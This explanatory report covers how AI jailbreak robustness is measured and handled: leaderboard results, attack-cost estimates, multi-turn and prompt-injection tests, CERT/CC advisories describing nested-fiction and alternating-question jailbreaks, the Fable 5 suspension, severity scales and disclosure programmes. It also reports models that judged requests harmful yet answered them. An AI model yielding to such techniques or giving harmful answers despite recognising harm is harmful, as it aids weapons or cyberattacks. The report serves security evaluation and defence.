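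Half of the requests state a harmful aim openly. The other half are technical and give no purpose, and outside experts checked whether anyone could make them sound harmless without changing their substance. This check partly answers the objection, raised against the past-tense experiment, that a reworded question may be an innocent one. However, the experts agreed less about the chemical and explosives requests.

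The table shows how many combinations were universal in at least one area.

| Model | Random combinations (of 1,000) | Expert's combinations (of 500) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6.3% of random ones. Many of the 448 jailbreaks reuse the same few techniques, so they represent fewer than 448 separate weaknesses. Expert and random attacks also did best in much the same areas, so the expert seems mainly to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently.

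Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. Screening outside the model may be one reason. When the researchers sent the requests without a jailbreak, the companies' systems blocked more than 80% of the biology requests to Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro before the model could answer. They blocked none of the requests about explosives or cyberattacks. But screening can't be the only reason the search fails, since OpenAI's system blocked hardly any of the chemical requests sent to GPT-5.6 Sol without a jailbreak, and the search found no universal jailbreak for chemical requests on that model either.

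The automated judge may also have missed some jailbreaks. It missed 23.6% of the answers that human labellers counted as harmful, and 33% of those about biology. If those misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every biology request would score only about 67% and fail to count as universal. They can't be that evenly spread, because the same judge recorded ten universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3, but the totals for Grok and Gemini are probably still too low. The totals of zero are less doubtful, since the labellers found no missed jailbreaks in 100 randomly chosen answers from each of two earlier Claude and GPT models.

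### What the prices mean

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), states that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that obtained harmful information in every area tested, but the full report doesn't support this. The $58 is the average spent on random search for each of the 63 jailbreaks found, which implies a total of about $3,700. All 63 were universal in at least one area, but none in biology. The $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro is the same kind of average.

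Timm and colleagues made a separate estimate of what an attacker would spend to find one jailbreak. Their imagined attacker takes random combinations one at a time, tries each on eight requests, and pays for a test on about 100 requests only if at least half of the eight succeed. Roughly,

cost = price per query × queries per combination × combinations tried

with an increase if the successful combinations are near-copies of one another. The estimates in dollars are:

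| Area | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 102 | 307 |
| Biological | over 14,200 | over 14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 136 | 393 |
| Explosives | 164 | 316 |
| Cyber | 206 | 581 |

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate is over $14,200 in all five areas.

There are three different prices for jailbreaking Grok 4.5's cyber safeguards. The announcement gives $24, which is again an average per jailbreak found. The table gives $206, and an attacker who skipped the eight-request trial would pay $954. The highest price is about 40 times the lowest, but the models ranked in the same order under every setting the researchers tried, so the ranking is more reliable than any single price.

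None of the prices include the work of building FAR.AI's software or the risk that a company notices hundreds of strange prompts and closes the attacker's account. But a jailbreak costs almost nothing once somebody has published it. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attackers got past V4-Pro's safeguards 98–100% of the time in every area tested.

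### What a zero result means

Suppose that a share *p* of all the combinations FAR.AI could have drawn are universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5. The chance that 1,000 random draws miss every one of them is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. If *p* is 0.3%, this is

0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so a higher share would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. With 95% confidence, then, the share is below about 0.3%. Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three: after *n* trials without a success, the upper limit is about 3/*n*.

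A limit of 0.3% still allows for many jailbreaks, because the techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. The limit for any single technique is also much higher. FAR.AI spread its draws evenly over the 23 techniques that carry the request, about 43 each, and zero successes in 43 draws is compatible with a success rate of up to about 7%.

The calculation gives no limit for attacks outside this pool. The red-teamer's 500 combinations were not a random sample, so their failure shows only that one skilled person's usual methods didn't work. FAR.AI also left out adaptive attacks because they cost more to run, though Timm and colleagues say these can be especially effective against the strongest models.

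A model with no universal jailbreaks may still give some harmful answers, because an attack that worked on 50 of the 72 requests would not count as universal. When the researchers sent each plain request ten times, GPT-5.6 Sol answered one of the 36 technical cyber requests at least once. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 180 technical requests and none of the 180 that stated a harmful aim. When the researchers asked Grok 4.5 to rate the technical requests, 179 of the 180 counted as harmful, including at least 14 of the 15 it answered. This resembles the cases in which Zhao and colleagues found that a model registered harm and answered anyway, although FAR.AI also counted a refusal to give a rating as "harmful".

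The figure of $14,200 comes from the same reasoning. With no successes, the cost formula would give an infinite price, so the researchers used the highest success rate consistent with zero successes. The result depends on how long they searched, and twice as many failed draws would have roughly doubled it. Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.5's biology safeguards have the same figure, but this doesn't show that they are equally strong. The figure is also an average, so some attackers would spend less. At a success rate of 0.3%, half of all attackers would find a jailbreak within about 230 draws.

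### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak. Its best-known comparison is between two unnamed systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, that were both tested on requests about biological misuse. An expert took ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the earlier system. The later system required a new jailbreak, which took an expert more than seven hours to develop, about 40 times as long.

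The institute links such improvements to extra layers of safeguards and to companies' efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks quickly. But comparing two systems doesn't show a trend across the industry, and the time needed to find a jailbreak depends on what the expert already knows. If the earlier system's weakness had not been public, jailbreaking it might also have taken hours.

Progress has also been uneven across subjects and systems. Davies puts the time needed to find a jailbreak at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. He also says that open models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

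More capable models are not reliably harder to break. In data from a public contest, the institute found that models' scores on a difficult science test explained less than 10% of the variation in their robustness. FAR.AI similarly found that the newer Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more, in every area except biology.

Hours of skilled work may cost less than a random search, so a high price for random search may not discourage an expert. At an assumed $200 an hour, seven hours of skilled work would cost $1,400, about a tenth of FAR.AI's $14,200. The two figures concern different models, and the institute's report covers systems released up to October 2025, so this comparison doesn't show what it would cost to jailbreak Claude Fable 5.

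### Attacks over several turns

FAR.AI fixed all its messages in advance, but people who want help usually read the refusal and try something else. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested attacks that adapt in this way at Cisco, a networking company that also sells security products for AI. They sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 closed models and separately ran 6,986 attacks in conversations, where the attacker could reword a refused request, split it into parts or take on a persona. The table gives the success rates for some of the models.

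| Model | Single prompt (%) | Several turns (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19 | 11.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74 | 24.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10 | 73.35 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98 | 43.47 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15 | 88.30 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05 | 7.89 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61 | 28.87 |

Conley and Chang conclude that single-prompt tests poorly predict how a model holds up in conversation, but the Amazon results suggest another explanation for part of the gap. An attacker in a conversation can always open with the single prompt, so multi-turn attacks should succeed at least as often as single-prompt attacks on the same request. They succeeded much less often on the Amazon models, so the two sets of attacks probably differed in difficulty. GPT-5.4's ninefold rise may therefore come partly from different requests or prompts. The conversations also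 contained about five attacks each on average, and attacks in the same conversation are unlikely to be independent, so the real uncertainty is probably greater than the report's margins of error.

The clearest comparison is between Grok with reasoning on and Grok with reasoning off, which faced the same tests. Turning reasoning on cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks by about half. This setting can matter as much as the choice of model, but customers may not know which setting a product uses. FAR.AI ran Grok 4.5 at its highest reasoning level, so the jailbreaks it found did not depend on a weak setting.

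Among the single prompts, a technique labelled "soft paraphrase" succeeded 29.21% of the time across the 15 models, second only to a form of impersonation at 37.50%. Cisco's team had picked some prompts because they were known to succeed often, so 29.21% is not the success rate of an ordinary paraphrase. The most successful single prompts also concerned hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, which companies may guard against less heavily than requests about weapons. This may help explain why Claude and GPT models failed some of Cisco's tests, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for them in its own.

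### How success grows with attempts

The chance of finding a jailbreak grows with the number of attempts, at a rate that depends on how the attacker chooses them. FAR.AI's random draws are a simple case because earlier failures did not influence later draws. The table gives the chance of finding at least one universal jailbreak at the rates for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and at the highest rate compatible with finding none.

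| Share of combinations that work | 10 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3% (Grok 4.5) | 48% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1.8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 17% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 0.3% (upper limit after a zero) | 3% | 26% | 95% |

A test of ten random combinations would miss Gemini 3.1 Pro's weakness five times out of six. Because 46% of the red-teamer's combinations worked on Gemini, testing ten of those instead would find a jailbreak almost every time.

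Gray Swan (2025), an AI security company, and the UK AI Security Institute ran a month-long public contest in which people tried to make 22 models, acting as agents, carry out 44 harmful behaviours. Of their 1.8 million attempts, 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 3.4% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts and a 97% chance in 100. The real figures for a given model could be far higher or lower, because the rate combines strong and weak models, and people learn from their failures and repeat what works.

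One test in Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026, measures how often at least one of 15 attacks succeeds when the attacks hide instructions in material the model reads. The rate was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to iAfrica, a news site that drew on TechCrunch's reporting. If all the test cases were equally hard and the attacks independent, each attack would succeed about 0.16% of the time against the Google model and 17% against Nvidia's.

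These attacks, called prompt injections, don't test resistance to rewording, and a good result on them doesn't necessarily carry over to jailbreaks. Google's models did best in this test. Gemini 3.1 Pro did badly in FAR.AI's, but it was an older model and faced different attacks. iAfrica also reports that the tracker found safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakening under sustained pressure, but gives no figures.

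### Comparing the designs

The tests differ in ways that affect both their results and how far readers can rely on them.

| Test | Who chose the attacks | Could attackers adapt? | Who paid | What they tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI leaderboard | A random draw and one red-teamer | No | FAR.AI | Named models, with the companies' screening |
| UK AI Security Institute | Its own experts | Yes | UK government | Mostly unnamed systems, with their safeguards |
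| Cisco | Its security team | Yes, over several turns | Cisco | Named models, without a product's added filters |
| Gray Swan contest | Members of the public | Yes | Organisers, with $171,800 in prizes | 22 models acting as agents |
| Gray Swan tracker | Gray Swan | Not stated | Gray Swan | Named models acting as agents |

FAR.AI's design is the best of the five for comparing companies, because every model faced the same fixed attacks. It is a poor test of how the strongest models would fare against a determined attacker. The institute's expert testing comes closer to that, but outsiders can't check a result for an unnamed system or tell whether another expert would have taken half as long.

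None of the testers is fully independent of the industry. FAR.AI and the institute work with developers whose models they test, which gives them access and possibly a reason to soften their criticism. Cisco has a commercial interest in finding that models need extra protection. Gray Swan developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, but it says it pays for its public tests and controls the findings. Nvidia's model came last in the prompt-injection results.

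Most of these tests also used the models' APIs, so the published figures may not apply to a product whose operator adds filters or chooses a different reasoning setting.

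## Cases from deployed systems

In a test, researchers decide when the search for a jailbreak starts and stops. Once a product is public, anyone can find one at any time, and the developer may hear about it from the finder, from social media or not at all. Case reports show what happens after a jailbreak is found. In June 2026, a single finding led to two of the most capable models in the world being withdrawn for more than two weeks.

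### Prompts that users shared in 2022 and 2023

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and users were soon posting prompts meant to make it ignore its rules. The best known was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", which Kumari still gives as a standard example. For *Do Anything Now* (2023), researchers gathered such prompts from sources including Reddit, Discord and websites that collect prompts, then tested them on language models.

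Some users kept revising their prompts, so a developer who blocked one version could soon face the next. Over time, sharing shifted from discussion forums towards the prompt-collecting sites.

It is harder to establish how long a prompt worked than how long it stayed online, because a prompt can remain on a website for years after it stops working. To find out when a prompt was patched, someone would have to test it on the same product every few days, sending it several times in each test because answers vary, and note when it began to fail. Even then, the cause might be a new model rather than a fix aimed at that prompt.

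By the time of OpenAI's 2025 tests, well-known scripts of this kind had largely stopped working on Anthropic's Claude models.

### Two advisories from CERT/CC

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has passed reports of software flaws to the companies concerned since 1988. In 2025 it began to publish advisories on jailbreaks too. The first, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), appeared in January and describes a method based on questions about a particular period in history. The method seems related to the past-tense questions that Andriushchenko and Flammarion had tested the year before, but a user found this one in a product. The advisory, written by Cullen, includes a reply from OpenAI, which thanked the finder and said it was constantly working to make its models more robust while keeping them useful.

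The second advisory, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), followed in April and described two methods. In the first, which the finder named "Inception", the user sets up a fictional scenario and then another inside it. In the second, the user alternates between ordinary and forbidden questions. According to CERT/CC, Inception worked with almost identical wording on eight companies' products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and the second method worked on seven.

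CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks low in severity on their own. It was more concerned that the same words worked nearly everywhere, which it took as a sign of a systemic weakness. An attacker who can reuse one script across eight products doesn't need to study any of them, and each company has to fix the problem separately.

Readers can't tell from the advisory which company made which of those repairs, on which day, or whether the repairs also worked against a different story. CERT/CC notified most of the companies on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, and published on 25 April, so most had 50 days' notice and X had 17. CERT/CC writes that various companies sent statements and changed their services, but it prints a statement only from DeepSeek and records that six others sent none. DeepSeek called the finding a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in the system's architecture. The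 advisory lists DeepSeek's product as affected by Inception in one place and as not affected in another.

### The order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong cyber safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive work.

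Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, promptly told the company, according to Fortune's reconstruction, *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

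On their account, the government heard about the finding almost by accident, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a White House call about something else. Officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes a more deliberate warning, in which Amazon called officials to share a report and at least five other companies also called. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source quoted in Politico, who said the government had asked Amazon for its view of the model.

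Accounts of Friday 12 June conflict too. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Both accounts could be true if the earlier talks never mentioned such a threat.

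Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties. It didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which describes a copy seen by Bloomberg News. US export rules treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the ban covered some of Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

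### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic objected the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It described the finding as a narrow jailbreak that had uncovered a few minor vulnerabilities, which were already known and which other public models could also find. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards before release without finding a universal jailbreak. The company had never claimed that narrow jailbreaks were impossible, and it argued that if every developer had to recall a model over one, new releases would essentially stop.

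It later reported tests to support this. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Eight models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of the exploit.

David Sacks, a White House adviser, made most of the administration's public case. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and had dismissed the finding as isolated. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a congressional committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also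 confirmed there was no review across government departments and said none was required.

Anthropic and the officials were partly answering different questions. Anthropic considered what an attacker would gain from the results in Amazon's report. Officials seem to have been more worried about what else a user might get from such a powerful model once its safeguards had failed. If weaker models can do everything in the report, the report gave attackers very little. But those tests don't show whether the same method would have uncovered flaws that only Fable 5 could find. Anthropic says the method exposed no abilities unique to its strongest models.

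Anthropic also ran the tests itself, and it had a stake in the results because it wanted to restore its product. Katie Moussouris, who heads the firm Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, agreed that the response was out of proportion and said the researchers had asked what ordinary defenders would ask. However, she got the report from Anthropic. The exploit code is harder to dismiss as routine. In July, Anthropic published a list of uses that Fable's classifiers should block, which includes exploit development under "high-risk dual use". Finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find is in a lower-risk category.

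The government's evidence is even thinner, because it has not published the evaluation Kessler mentioned. The news site Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but it could not establish why they suspected this. Anthropic said that the White House had never raised Chinese access in their talks. Herrera and Nolan also cite Washington Post reporting that officials had lost trust in Anthropic over which organisations could use Mythos, and that the National Security Agency was pushing for export controls before Fable 5 came out. Because there were so many other motives, the case is a poor guide to how severe a jailbreak must be before a government steps in.

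### The return to service

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but talks reached an impasse two days later. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no developer can provide.

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a listed group of organisations to use Mythos 5 again. His letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), also let Anthropic's foreign staff use it. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back the next day. The controls lasted 18 days and the public went without Fable 5 for about 19, which is why some accounts give different figures.

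Lutnick attached conditions. According to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if the company fails to do so.

The technical fix was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, users see a notice and the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than before, though Anthropic doesn't say how many more. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong.

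The 99% figure is for the reported technique, and Anthropic gives no result for altered versions. In the Rapid Response experiments, repaired guards did best against attacks they had already been exposed to. A month later, FAR.AI's search found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026), but a narrow jailbreak like Amazon's would not have counted as one.

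### Grading a jailbreak

Companies and governments have long used a shared system called CVSS to score software flaws. Jailbreaks had no common equivalent in June 2026, though some organisations had built their own scoring systems. For instance, 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* introduces a system that scores jailbreak methods by severity, flexibility and real-world impact.

In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Graders score a jailbreak on four points: what it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily someone can find it. They add up the scores to get a level, which they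 may raise but not lower. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, grading stops at CJS-0.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, has since released the first version of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* finds it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on this version in the meantime. The framework gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope measure severity, and ease of deployment and discovery measure likelihood.

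The framework covers cyberattacks, but the book club can serve as a harmless example. Suppose the club is reading an advance copy of a novel that nobody has reviewed, and a member finds that the heroine's letter reveals the whole ending. The table gives the two ends of each score and one possible grading of the letter.

| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 | The letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | Similar to a model without safeguards | 3 |
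| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works for two or more unrelated kinds of attack without a redesign | 1 |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can use it with little effort | 3 |
| Ease of discovery | Requires great expense, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up | 2 |

The letter scores 3 for capability gain because an assistant without safeguards could not reveal more and the ending is not available anywhere else. Its scope is narrow because it obtains only endings, but it deserves more than 0 because it works for other novels too. Any member could type the request, so deployment is easy. Discovery gets a 2 because the member thought of the letter in an afternoon but hasn't told anyone.

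Severity comes to 4 and likelihood to 5, for a total of 9 out of 12. The framework turns the combined result into a rating from low to critical, but Tom's Hardware doesn't give the cut-offs. The middle scores also depend partly on judgement, and another grader might reasonably give the letter a 2 for scope.

If the novel then comes out and every review gives away the ending, the letter works as well as before, but its capability gain falls to 0. The Forum treats capability gain as the most important score, and it limits how far the other three can move the rating. A jailbreak that scores 0 still needs to be dealt with, but under ordinary policies and security ratings. Anthropic makes the same point with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it that month would have been serious, but today any scanner can detect the flaw.

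Because the baseline moves, a jailbreak of a better-guarded model is rated less severe once a competitor releases an equally capable model with poor safeguards, even though the attacker can do just as much damage. The reasoning is that a patch would then prevent little, since the attacker could use the other model. But if every developer reasons this way, none has much incentive to improve first.

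Neither scheme would have settled the dispute over Fable 5. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding adds nothing to existing tools, so it belongs at CJS-0. Officials who believed that it unlocked dangerous abilities would have scored it higher. A shared scale would at least have shown that they disagreed about whether the finding adds to existing tools, which can be tested by giving the same task to other public models. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws lessons for developing such a scale from two decades of scoring software vulnerabilities.

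### How reports reach developers

A severity score is useful only if somebody reports the jailbreak. In August 2026, Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete way to report one. Both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anyone who finds one has to apply to the programme, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The company then grades the finding by rules the finder can't see, and the finder may not discuss it without permission. Anthropic requires permission even after it has fixed the jailbreak.

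After the suspension, Anthropic launched a programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 that is more open than the weapons programme. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. The programme pays nothing, however. Gleave and Barton-Cooper think outside pressure explains the contrast better than any difference in risk.

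Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google says such problems need long-term work across several disciplines, so it relies on feedback buttons in its products. Gleave and Barton-Cooper reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. This holds for close variants of those examples, but repairs have worked much less well against different attacks. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the email address SpaceXAI provides, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

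People who find a jailbreak have several reasons to keep it private. Testing for harmful answers breaks most developers' terms of use, and the legal protections that security researchers rely on may not cover it. Some finders won't sign an agreement that could silence them indefinitely. Others can sell the jailbreak or want to keep using it. Gleave and Barton-Cooper cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, and such users have a strong reason to hide what works. Publishing a powerful jailbreak is no better for public safety than keeping it private, since anyone can copy it before the developer has a fix.

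The pair want an independent organisation to receive reports, grade them, notify every affected company and set a deadline after which the finder may publish. Both find jailbreaks and would benefit from better terms, but their proposal closely follows what CERT/CC has long done for software. Parts of it already exist. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information, and in July 2026 university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC.

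### How long a patch takes

Developers publish almost nothing about how long they take to fix a jailbreak. Gleave and Barton-Cooper propose an organisation that would publish this time for each model, among other statistics.

Neither of the two best-documented cases shows how long developers take to repair a running product. CERT/CC's April advisory gives the dates on which it notified companies but not the dates of their repairs. The Fable 5 repair took at most about three weeks, the time between Amazon's finding and the model's return. Anthropic may have finished the classifier well before then, since the return also depended on the government. The model was offline throughout, so nobody could use the jailbreak during the repair, whereas patching a running product leaves its users exposed until the fix arrives.

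Anthropic has since promised to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, and to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. It has set no deadline for less severe jailbreaks.

To measure how long a jailbreak takes to patch, a developer would need at least four dates: when the jailbreak first worked, when someone reported it, when the developer confirmed it, and when the fix reached users. The first date is usually unknown. Even if a developer fixes every jailbreak within two days of a report, some may have worked for months before they were reported.

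### Failures that leave no report

The number of published cases is a poor measure of how often safeguards fail. It rises when a company offers prizes or a model attracts attention, and falls when a company has no working address for reports. A count of published cases against xAI in October 2025 would have missed Barton-Cooper's finding, although it was already in the company's inbox. A person who gets a harmful answer by rewording a question has no reason to tell anyone, so the developer will know only if its monitoring catches the exchange. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days partly to help catch such exchanges.

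Two independent searches can give a rough idea of how much remains undiscovered. Suppose one team finds 20 ways to get the ending out of the book club's assistant, another finds 15, and 5 are on both lists. The first team has found a third of the second team's 15. If that is typical, its 20 are also about a third of the total, which would be

20 × 15 / 5 = 60

Together the teams have found 30 different weaknesses, so about 30 are still unknown. The calculation assumes that the teams worked independently and that every weakness was equally easy to find. Real teams read the same forums and find the same easy jailbreaks, so their lists overlap too much and the estimate comes out too low. Outsiders can't make even this estimate for a commercial model, because the confidentiality terms of the bounty programmes prevent them from comparing full lists of findings.
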